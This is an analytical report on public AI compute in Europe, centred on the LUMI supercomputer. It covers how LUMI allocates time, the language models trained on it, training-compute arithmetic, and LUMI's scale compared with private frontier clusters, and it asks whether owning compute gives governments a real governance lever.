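# National Supercomputers for AI and Public Compute as a Governance Lever

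## What public AI compute is and what it means to govern with it

In AI policy, "compute" usually means the processing power used to train or run AI models. Public compute is compute that a government owns, part-owns, buys or subsidises so that others can use it. Its most familiar form is the national supercomputer. LUMI, for example, is a supercomputer in Finland on which researchers and companies from across Europe train language models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, owns it, and the Finnish computing centre CSC hosts it. Governments build such machines mainly to give their own scientists and firms a resource that few of them could afford alone. Some AI governance researchers also see them as a possible way to influence how AI develops, because whoever controls a scarce input to a technology may gain some say in its development. A government with a supercomputer controls a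 small share of that input, and how much influence this gives it, and over whom, is an open question.

### Operations and hours

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly it predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Accelerators, or GPUs, do most of the arithmetic in both training and inference.

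The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. The Latvian company Tilde used LUMI to train TildeOpen, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). The run therefore took about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

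Public machines grant time in GPU-hours, not FLOP. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, but people count accelerators differently. Under LUMI's *Billing policy*, a GPU-hour means one full MI250X, the AMD accelerator in LUMI, for one hour. Each node (a single server within the machine) has four of them, so a job on four nodes for 24 hours uses 384 GPU-hours. But each MI250X consists of two chips that software treats as separate devices, and some researchers count those instead. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of training data, reports 10,752 GPU-hours for an 84-hour run on 16 nodes, which LUMI would bill as 5,376. An official comparing two grants can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even before accounting for differences in chip speed.

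### How a supercomputer differs from a commercial cloud

Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company. A supercomputer differs from an ordinary cloud in its wiring, how users get access, and how they pay.

The wiring matters because all the chips in a training run work on the same model. TildeOpen's developers trained it on batches of about 4.7 million tokens, and after each batch the chips had to combine their corrections to the model before any could continue. Two trillion tokens require about 424,000 such rounds, and a slow link would leave hundreds of chips idle in every one. On LUMI, each accelerator has its own 200-gigabit-per-second connection to the network, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). General-purpose rented servers usually lack such links, but the large commercial clusters that train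 frontier models have them too.

The queue is more distinctive. A LUMI user submits a job and waits until the scheduling program, Slurm, finds enough free nodes. According to LUMI's *Slurm partitions*, a job in the main GPU queue may use at most 1,024 of the machine's 2,978 GPU nodes, for at most two days. The training course *Slurm on LUMI* (2025) explains that a team that wants all of them must make a special request and can get a six-hour slot on a Sunday, because the operators first have to let other jobs finish and hold the nodes empty. These rules suit training models and running experiments, but they suit a chatbot badly because it must answer at any hour for as long as it has users.

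LUMI's owners award computing time to projects, whereas a cloud company sells it by the hour. According to LUMI's *Get Started*, half of the machine's time belongs to the countries that paid for it, in proportion to their contributions, and EuroHPC allocates the other half. All jobs run on the whole system, with no hardware set aside for any partner. Awarding time matters for governance because a public owner can ask what a project is for before granting access, while a cloud company mainly needs to know that a customer can pay.

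### One project, from application to running job

In November 2023 the European Commission opened the Large AI Grand Challenge, a contest for start-ups and small firms that wanted to build a large model on a EuroHPC machine. Applications closed on 13 February 2024 and the Commission announced the winners on 26 June, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge*. The four winners, chosen from 94 proposals, shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and the Italian machine Leonardo, to use over twelve months. Tilde received 2 million of those GPU-hours, on LUMI. In return, the Commission wanted each winner to release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, according to LUMI's announcement.

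After awarding computing time, the granting body creates a project and invites the lead researcher, who logs in through a home institution, accepts the terms of use and then invites the rest of the team. This is the general procedure in LUMI's user guide, and EuroHPC projects have had a new common portal since 15 April 2026. The team then writes a job script. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025), a guide from the OpenGPT-X project, includes one for the German machine JUWELS Booster. The script's opening lines name the account to charge, the queue, two nodes with four GPUs each and a time limit of 20 minutes. The rest starts the training program and gives it the location of the training text. The scheduler needs very little else, and no information about what the model will be able to do.

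Tilde began the main phase of training on 15 March 2025, almost nine months after the award. According to its public log (Tilde, 2025), the run was a third done by mid-April and half done on 12 May, later than planned because of bug fixes and "waiting for GPU allocations". By 16 July the model had been trained on all 2 trillion tokens. The run used 768 accelerators on 192 nodes, about 6% of LUMI's GPU nodes, and took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. If Bergmanis and colleagues count hours as LUMI bills them, that is roughly 81 days of computing spread over four months. Under the two-day limit, the run would have needed at least forty consecutive jobs, each starting from the saved state of the one before. During the run, Tilde secured another 140,000 GPU-hours on LUMI for fine-tuning, and 1.2 million on JUPITER, a newer EuroHPC machine. A developer that depends on public compute requests it repeatedly,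 and the owner can set terms each time.

### EuroHPC

The EU established EuroHPC on 28 September 2018 to pool European and national money for supercomputers. CORDIS's *Leading the way in European Supercomputing* puts the combined budget at €7 billion. In July 2021, the Council of the European Union replaced the founding law with *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which is still in force. The Council has since amended it twice to support AI.

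The first of these amendments took effect on 9 July 2024 and added AI Factories, supercomputers with support services for AI users, chiefly start-ups and small firms. It grew out of a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to open Europe's supercomputers to start-ups working on "trustworthy" AI (EuroHPC JU, 2024). In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added AI Gigafactories, much larger facilities for very large models. The Council reasoned that even the most advanced AI Factories would develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and that the next frontier models would need at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI Factories had. It cited competitiveness, science and strategic autonomy as reasons for the new facilities. It presented them as capacity that Europe lacked, and hardly at all as a way to influence how safely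 people build AI.

### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made that second argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The nineteen researchers came from universities, civil society and industry, and several worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers because of this.

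The argument begins by comparing compute with the other things AI needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them after publication. Talent is hard to measure, and a free society rightly limits control over people. Chips are different in four respects:

- Large clusters are detectable. By the authors' arithmetic, a machine with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.
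- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds one can cut other people off from it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's.
- They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second.
- Their supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

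Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties can give a government three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing what, for instance because cloud companies must report very large training runs. Allocation is shifting computing power towards some developers and projects and away from others. Enforcement is responding when someone breaks a rule, most simply by withdrawing access. They also sketch chips designed not to join large clusters, or to start a big training run only after several parties have authorized it, but they describe these as speculative and disagree among themselves about which of their ideas would be desirable.

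The paper treats government investment in national supercomputers, and the assignment of their time to users, as perhaps the standard example of compute allocation. The hope is that governments will use compute to develop protective technologies, such as cyberdefence, before the dangers arrive. But the paper cautions that extra compute is useless without people who can work with it, and that subsidised projects still need oversight because public grants have sometimes funded unjustifiably risky science. It also notes that many economists would object to providing compute because they prefer giving people cash to giving them goods. Researchers with cash could choose any machine, but the government would then lose any influence it had as the owner of one.

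The four properties are not equally useful to a government that owns the compute. Detectability is of little use, because the government already knows about its own supercomputer. The concentrated supply chain is a disadvantage, because the government has to buy from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Measurement and exclusion are more useful, because the operator can meter every GPU-hour and close an account. But exclusion has a limited effect, since a developer turned away from LUMI loses access only to that machine.

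Sastry and colleagues discuss the risks of governing compute at length. Monitoring computing jobs can expose personal data and trade secrets, and a regulator that collects details of frontier training runs becomes a target for spies. Central control over compute also brings political power, which companies may try to capture and governments may use to suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities. They therefore want controls to exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing, and to come with legal safeguards and regular review. The concern about power also applies, in a milder form, to an owner of compute, because an agency that decides which projects receive compute partly decides which science gets done.

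They also concede that some capable models need little compute, a weakness that an owner may be better placed than a regulator to address. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than TildeOpen. A reporting rule for giant training runs would miss a dangerous biological model of that size. Such a project would fit within a public grant like Tilde's, but its developers would first have to tell the owner what they meant to do, and the owner could ask further questions.

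### Owner and regulator

By early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, governments were already investing in domestic compute capacity, subsidising access to compute, restricting chip exports and requiring companies to report large training runs. The state spends money on machines or computing time in the first two cases, and sets rules for machines owned by others in the last two.

A state that owns a supercomputer can attach conditions to its use or refuse access, but only for people who ask to use it. Regulation can also apply to developers who have asked the state for nothing, but it requires legal authority. The United States used such authority in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose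 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, is also regulation, as are the American controls on chip sales to China. None of these measures requires the state to own compute. In evidence to the British government's *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance experts made separate recommendations to give academics more compute and to monitor how AI developers in general use theirs.

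The subject here is the government's role as the owner of a supercomputer. Regulation is included for comparison, since a government might achieve by law what it cannot achieve through its own machine.

### When a measure counts as a lever

A measure is a governance lever if an AI developer acts differently because of it. Compliance alone is weak evidence of this, because developers also comply with conditions that require only what they had already planned to do.

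Tilde's case suggests that the supercomputer's public owner changed what the firm could build but probably had little effect on how it behaved. The Commission asked for an open licence for non-commercial use or, failing that, a publication. LUMI reports that Tilde released TildeOpen under a licence that also allows commercial use, which is more than the contest required. The condition may have had some influence, but it is unlikely to be the reason the model is open. Tilde's chief executive, Artūrs Vasiļevskis, called LUMI's power "essential" to the result. He had reason to be polite to a sponsor, but 1.5 million GPU-hours is a lot for a small language-technology firm to buy, and without the grant the model might well have been smaller or come later.

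Some of an owner's rules very likely change behaviour. Under a policy that LUMI (2026) adopted on EuroHPC's decision, operators cut a larger non-industrial project's allocation to 60% of the original total if the project has used 40% of it or less after six months. This gives teams a reason to start early. But the rule concerns timing, and a team can obey it while training something reckless. A measure counts as a lever over safety only if it changes something that bears on safety, such as what a team trains or how it tests a model before release.

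## What LUMI has contributed to AI capacity

Tilde is one of thousands of LUMI users, and some need the machine more than others. A developer with a good alternative can decline a supercomputer owner's conditions and go elsewhere. To judge LUMI as a governance lever, it helps to know what it has added to Europe's AI capacity and which users could have managed without it.

### The machine and its use

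LUMI opened in 2022 in the Finnish town of Kajaani. According to CSC, a consortium of eleven European countries hosts it for EuroHPC: Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the machine under a 2020 contract worth about €145 million. A successor, LUMI-AI, should replace it from the second half of 2027.

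LUMI's GPU nodes contain 11,912 MI250X accelerators. Their combined peak speed in bfloat16, a number format commonly used for training, is 4,562 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations), or about 383 trillion operations per second per accelerator. In June 2023 LUMI was the fastest supercomputer in Europe and the third fastest in the world, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). By 2026 it had slipped to ninth, and *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* puts the newer German machine JUPITER at about five times LUMI's bfloat16 speed.

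CSC runs LUMI on renewable electricity and feeds its waste heat into Kajaani's district heating network, according to LUMI. Cooling and other overheads add only about 4% to the electricity the computers use.

By mid-2025, nearly 7,000 people had used a total of 140 million GPU-hours on LUMI. Its 11,912 accelerators running continuously would provide about 104 million GPU-hours a year, so this is roughly 16 months of the whole machine's capacity. At around the same time, LUMI's operators counted nearly 3,000 research projects, more than half of which involved AI. That category covers both language models and climate simulations that contain a small neural network. The figure also counts projects rather than hours, so AI's share of LUMI's computing time could be higher or lower.

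### How large the training runs were

The best-documented large language model from LUMI's early years is Poro 34B, which Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024), in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, trained on 1 trillion tokens of Finnish, English and computer code. Most of the team worked at the University of Turku or at Silo AI, a Finnish company. The model has 34 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb the run took

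6 × (3.4 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The training compute was about a fiftieth of the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. The team used 512 accelerators, which together processed 174,378 tokens per second. At that speed, processing a trillion tokens takes 66 days and about 820,000 GPU-hours.

The same arithmetic gives a rough size for the other well-known language models trained on LUMI. The GPU-hours marked as estimates in the table are based on the assumption that each accelerator worked as fast as in the Poro run.

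| Model | Developers | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | 340,000 (estimate) |
| Poro 34B | University of Turku, Silo AI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 820,000 |
| Viking 33B | University of Turku, Silo AI | 33 billion | 2 trillion | 4 × 10^23 | 1.6 million (estimate) |
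| Poro 2 70B | University of Turku, AMD Silo AI | 70 billion | 165 billion, added to Llama 3.1 | 7 × 10^22 | 280,000 (estimate) |
| TildeOpen | Tilde | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 million |
| Reference models | HPLT, OpenEuroLLM | 2.15 billion each | 100 billion each | 1.3 × 10^21 each | 3,000 each |

Even counting 38 of the small reference models, these runs total less than 5 million GPU-hours, about 3% of what users had consumed by mid-2025. Smaller versions, failed runs and experiments would raise the figure, but the models that governments like to cite have still taken only a small share of the computing time used on LUMI.

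### Models for small languages

Fewer than six million people speak Finnish as their first language, and they have not written enough text to train a large model on Finnish alone. *FinGPT* (2023) tried this on LUMI, and its 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than its 8-billion-parameter one. Luukkonen and colleagues took this as a sign that there was too little Finnish text for the larger model. By adding English and code to the training data for a later model, Poro, they raised the score on FIN-bench, a set of mostly multiple-choice tests in Finnish, to 66.3, from 49.7 for the better FinGPT model.

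But they doubted the test, because Meta's Llama 33B, a mainly English model, also beat FinGPT on it with 53.4. So they had each model continue Finnish news headlines and thesis titles, and used GPT-4 to compare the results. GPT-4 preferred Llama's text to Poro's in at most 2% of cases, while FinGPT and Poro came out about even. Poro's improvement over FinGPT was therefore more in knowledge and problem-solving than in fluency. Poro's score is also hard to compare with those of newer models, because *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) has replaced the old test and keeps only tasks that give stable results.

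The Finnish developers then stopped training from scratch. In *Continued Pretraining*, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a further 165 billion tokens, 30% of them Finnish. The average score on Finnish tests rose from 39.2 to 50.0 for the smaller model, Poro 2 8B, and from 60.3 to 64.2 for Poro 2 70B. The larger model got worse at programming, with its score on one common test falling from 57.3 to 48.8. After further training as a chatbot, Poro 2 70B won 66% of Finnish comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's newer model of the same size, according to AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card*.

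Building on Llama 3.1 gave the Finnish team a good Finnish model for relatively little additional compute. Meta had already trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, some ninety times as many as the Finnish team added. LUMI supplied roughly the last one percent of the compute, which the team used to improve the model's Finnish, which Meta had given little attention.

By July 2026 the team had a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step in Finnish. *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Hakala, Luoma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 57% of the problems in a Finnish translation of AIME 2026, an American school mathematics contest. Ministral 3 8B, a recent model of similar size from the French company Mistral, solved 4%. Mistral does not list Finnish among that model's supported languages, and the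 comparison includes only small models, so the result is evidence of a useful strength in Finnish but little evidence of how far the model is from the frontier. LUMI was no longer enough by itself, and the team ran the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, on a private cluster with newer AMD chips.

Viking, which covers the Nordic languages, is harder to judge. In AMD's *Viking 7B/13B/33B* (2024), the developers claimed "best-in-class performance in all Nordic languages". But LumiOpen's download page, *Viking 33B*, still lists full evaluation results as coming "with the final model", although the version trained on 2 trillion tokens is already available there. As of March 2026, the European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how well developers document their models, had found no research paper on Viking. By the table's estimate, Viking used about as much of LUMI as TildeOpen did,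 but outsiders have learned much less from it.

Bergmanis and colleagues tested TildeOpen more thoroughly. At predicting unseen text, it was 13.8% better than Google's Gemma 2 in the Baltic languages but only 4.6% better in West Germanic ones such as German. In the smaller languages, human reviewers found up to ten times fewer language errors in TildeOpen's output than in Gemma 2's. The comparison is already dated, since Gemma 2 came out in 2024. The researchers also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of much larger ones, because they wanted to test their own training choices. This is reasonable for research, but a Latvian company choosing a model in 2026 would want those competitors included.

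Some evidence suggests that the gap these projects address still exists. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B, a recent American model with published training data, scored 39.3 in Hungarian and 55.7 in Danish on a test of common sense. The smaller European model EuroLLM-22B scored 55.8 and 68.5. The strongest models of 2026, which do not include OLMo 3, may well handle Hungarian better. But a developer who wants to inspect a model's training data, or train it further, has fewer good options in Hungarian than in English.

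None of the LUMI models was a frontier model, even when new. Luukkonen and colleagues wrote that releasing Poro "does not introduce any new classes of risk". LUMI's owners have therefore had little dangerous capability to govern so far.

### Research results

Some of the computing time on LUMI has produced findings that are useful beyond any particular model. Muennighoff and colleagues studied what happens when a developer runs out of text and has to repeat it. They trained many models side by side, at one point using about 8,800 accelerators, or 86% of those LUMI then had. Luukkonen and colleagues drew the main lesson that repetition is worthwhile up to about four times and loses value quickly after that, so they used their Finnish text four times in training Poro. Tilde relied on the same research when it repeated text in its scarcest languages up to two and a half times.

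OLMo is also mainly a research instrument. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (*OLMo*, 2024) published the training data, the code and more than 500 snapshots of the model from different points in training, so that outsiders could study how a language model comes to behave as it does, including its biases and risks. As a product it was ordinary, averaging 69.3 on eight common-sense tests, against 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the untuned model scored 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An improved version soon reached 52%, but by 2026 even that was far out of date. The snapshots are still useful because researchers who study how abilities or biases emerge need the intermediate stages, which most companies do not release.

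The European project HPLT has used LUMI to compare training data. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. To check its quality, the project trained small models that were identical except for their training data, which came from the new collection, HPLT's previous release or one of two rival collections. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open models for all official EU languages, reports that it and HPLT released 38 such reference models in July 2025.

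OpenEuroLLM's own large models have taken longer. The project received 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI in May 2025. In December, while still preparing its main models, it announced over 10 million more across LUMI and three other EuroHPC machines. By March 2026 it had released reference models, a catalogue of training data and a synthetic dataset (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

### Moving from Nvidia's software to AMD's

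Most AI software is written for Nvidia chips, and its fastest routines, called kernels, use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. LUMI's accelerators are made by AMD and need its equivalent platform, ROCm, so the first teams to train large models there had to adapt their tools before they could start.

The FinGPT team converted the CUDA kernels in Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used program for spreading one model over many chips. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the same program, and credit one co-author with making training fast on AMD hardware. This work became easier for later teams. Luukkonen and colleagues reused the FinGPT version for Poro, and by 2025 Zosa and colleagues recommended a newer ROCm version of a related program that was faster than the one they had used. Smaller projects often didn't need to adapt software because standard tools already worked. In the training slides *Developing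 an LLM using Finish with LUMI*, Sjöberg notes that the work had become easier except at very large scale, where Poro still needed a "highly tweaked" program.

The best test of whether the chips affect the finished model comes from OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model that Groeneveld and colleagues trained twice, once on LUMI's AMD chips and once on 216 Nvidia A100 chips provided by the American company MosaicML. After 2 trillion tokens, the two versions performed almost equally well. This suggests that a team that gets its software working on AMD chips loses little or no quality, but the comparison did not measure how long that work takes or how fast the training runs.

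Slow training was probably the biggest drawback for users. Utilisation is the fraction of a machine's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Poro trained at 174,378 tokens per second, which is about 36 petaFLOP per second of useful work, on 512 accelerators with a combined peak of 196 petaFLOP per second. Its utilisation was therefore about 18%, and TildeOpen's figures imply 17%. The small HPLT models reached about 31% if Oepen and colleagues count GPU-hours the way LUMI bills them. At 31%, Poro would have needed roughly 340,000 fewer GPU-hours.

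AMD's software is only part of the explanation. Small models are easier to run efficiently, and the Poro team saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice, but the 18% figure excludes the repeated calculations. Still, the range is wide enough that comparing machines by peak speed alone could badly mislead a government. Paying engineers to tune users' software may add as much usable compute as buying more chips.

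### The AI Factory

The LUMI AI Factory, which opened in April 2025, is mostly meant to provide this kind of help. It has not yet added a large new machine, so its users share the existing LUMI with everyone else until LUMI-AI arrives.

LUMI AI Factory's *Accelerating European AI innovation for research and development activities* (2026) lists 13 initial services in computing, data, training and expert advice. They are free for start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, researchers and the public sector, while large companies pay. CSC's *LUMI AI Factory integrates computing, data, and AI talent* describes the available data, which include recordings of spoken Finnish, pathology images, maps and an index of the European web. The AI Factory also has shared workspaces in Espoo and Helsinki, with another planned for Ostrava in the Czech Republic in spring 2026.

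CSC counts over 80 companies in Finland that have used LUMI, but the count covers the machine's whole life, so it is unclear how many the AI Factory brought in. In the best success story, DigiFarm, a Norwegian firm that makes software for farmers, brought its product to market six months sooner thanks to LUMI, according to LUMI's operators. They reported this on the day the AI Factory opened, so the new services cannot have been responsible. Bertenex is a better candidate for a company the AI Factory helped. The start-up began developing its own computer vision model for sports venues on LUMI in early 2026, according to CSC's *From small to large with LUMI supercomputer* (2026).

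These accounts come from the organisation that runs the machine, and operators rarely publicise the firms that gained nothing. They also seldom cover what a firm would have done without LUMI. CSC's *Orion*, for example, presents the drug company Orion as a LUMI success, but the company had already been using computers to design drugs for over two decades. LUMI may well have made that work faster.

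### What users would have done without LUMI

It is fairly clear that OLMo would have existed without LUMI, because the Allen Institute also trained the same model on MosaicML's chips with nearly the same result. LUMI gave the project more computing time and a useful check on AMD hardware.

The European teams had less money, so the commercial price of GPU time matters in their case. The MI250X has no standard rental price, but at an illustrative €1.50 per GPU-hour, Poro would have cost about €1.2 million and TildeOpen about €2.3 million. The four winners of the contest in which Tilde won its hours shared €1 million in cash. Even at half the assumed price, TildeOpen would have cost more than that whole sum. Without those hours, Tilde might have found an investor, but it seems more likely that it would have built a smaller model or adapted someone else's.

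Adapting an existing model costs much less than training one from scratch. *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer* (2024) adapted a Llama model to Estonian on four of LUMI's accelerators, using 1,184 GPU-hours for the main stage of training. At the same price, that is less than €1,800, which many university departments could afford. An owner who refused such a team access would delay it by a few weeks at most. Owners have the most leverage over European teams that want to train a large model from scratch, and these are a small minority of LUMI's users.

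Even they had other public machines to turn to. Tilde later won time on JUPITER, and OpenEuroLLM uses four machines at once. If LUMI alone had not existed, some of its projects would have moved to another EuroHPC machine and displaced the projects last in the queue, which might have had nothing to do with AI. EuroHPC therefore has a stronger position than the countries that host any one machine, because it allocates time on many.

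The 140 million GPU-hours used by mid-2025 would have cost €210 million at €1.50 each, compared with LUMI's purchase price of about €145 million. This comparison somewhat overstates LUMI's value, because the purchase price leaves out electricity, staff and buildings, and many users would have bought far fewer hours if they had been paying. CSC claims a much higher return, citing an independent study from early 2024 that, as LUMI reports, found 25 to 37 euros for every euro invested in its supercomputing services. But that study covered all of CSC's high-performance computing, from weather models to materials science, so it is of little use for estimating what another euro for AI would bring.

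The benefits have reached beyond the region because the models are open and people anywhere can use them. Poro 34B has few restrictions, while Poro 2 is subject to Meta's licence terms because it builds on Llama. The skills have largely stayed in the region. Researchers at Turku worked on FinGPT, Poro, Viking and Poro 2 in turn, and CSC staff gained experience by helping them.

In 2024, however, AMD, the American company that makes LUMI's accelerators, bought Silo AI for about $665 million. Silo AI had trained Viking on a European public machine and presented it partly as proof that developers could train large models on AMD chips. The team still collaborates with Turku and publishes Finnish models, but AMD now decides how long that continues.

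## How public machines compare in size with frontier AI

The largest known training run on LUMI took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. But the teams that trained models on this scale used only a few hundred accelerators each, so their runs are a poor guide to what the whole machine could do. Its full capacity matters for governance because the owner gains influence only over people who need the machine's compute, and frontier developers may need far more than any public machine can offer.

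### Estimating training time

An official can estimate how long a training run would take from four numbers:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

LUMI's 11,912 accelerators have a combined peak speed of 4.56 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, the machine does about 1.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk threshold, would therefore take about 72 days.

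Supercomputers use different chips, so analysts often measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit formats common in training. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the AI Factories, at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. The call's minimum is 75,000 for a moderate-sized Gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one.

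| Whole machine | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Days to 10^25 FLOP at 18% utilisation | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 4.6 × 10^18 | 141 | 72 | 51 |
| JUPITER | 2.4 × 10^19 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 9.9 × 10^19 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The figure for JUPITER seems sound, since its roughly fivefold lead over LUMI in 16-bit speed implies 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

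Utilisation is the least certain input, and halving it doubles the training time. Assuming 35% is optimistic for LUMI, where training reached about 18% for Poro and about 31% for much smaller models. Better software has probably raised utilisation since Poro, but a run on the whole machine would be harder to keep efficient. An official planning such a run on LUMI should probably allow three to five months.

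H100-equivalents can also mislead, because chips differ in how much they gain from less precise arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) divides a machine's speed in the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8-bit, by the H100's 8-bit speed. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but LUMI's MI250X is no faster, so LUMI counts as only 2,300 H100s by this method even though it matches about 4,600 in 16-bit training. Similarly, the Chinese machines in the paper's dataset count as 110,000 H100-equivalents, although their 16-bit speed would match about 190,000 H100s. Two such figures are comparable only if they use the same precision.

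### What peak speed leaves out

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data, and a large model does not fit on one chip. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program stores each parameter, the corrections to it, and running averages of those corrections. A model of TildeOpen's size would need about 480 gigabytes, but each of LUMI's accelerators has 128. The developer has to split the model across several accelerators, which spend part of their time exchanging intermediate results. Larger runs require more of this communication and break down more often, since one failed chip can stop all the others.

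The table also assumes that a single project gets the whole machine. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 410 days within the 1,024-node limit of LUMI's main queue and at Poro's utilisation, even if each job started as soon as the last one ended. EuroHPC could waive the limit, but thousands of other users would then lose most or all of their access for months. A run this large is technically possible on LUMI, but it would require a political decision about whose research to delay.

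Gigafactories will have a similar problem because they will also serve commercial customers. The EuroHPC JU wants gigafactory operators to give exceptionally large training runs "a single, undivided allocation", but only on a best-efforts basis.

On private clusters, training competes with inference for compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving its products. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, not final training runs. A company's total compute can therefore be many times what it uses to train any one model. Public supercomputers do little inference, so comparing totals exaggerates the gap in training capacity, though correcting for this would not close it.

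### The largest private clusters

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. By its estimates, the largest in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was second with 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was third with 818,000. Epoch AI reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

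JUPITER has about 1.6% of Colossus 2's capacity, and LUMI about 0.3%. At 35% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 FLOP in under five and a half hours.

A high place in the TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, is weak evidence that a country can compete in AI. JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the list includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and it ranks them by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for AI training.

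The largest clusters are also growing faster than governments can buy. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, Colossus 1 became the first site to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, the minimum for a large Gigafactory. EuroHPC JU's Gigafactory tender, published in July 2026, allows up to 18 months between signing a contract and opening. At the recent pace, the record would grow about sixfold in that time. Even then, a Gigafactory may open with only some of its chips and add the rest if more funding arrives.

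Developers rarely disclose how much compute a frontier model took, so estimates for 2026 are indirect. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. At that ratio, a run would use a tenth of Colossus 2, which would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of several in either direction. Colossus 2 reached its present size only recently, which suggests a lower figure for most of 2026. But a developer devoting a million H100-equivalents to one model for the same period would reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if the trend held, the largest run could use around 2.5 million of them within two years.

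A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation would occupy all of LUMI for ten years and all of JUPITER for nearly two. A machine with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take five and a half months. A full-sized Gigafactory could therefore train something like a 2026 frontier model if its other customers gave up their access for that long, but frontier models would probably have advanced by the time it opened.

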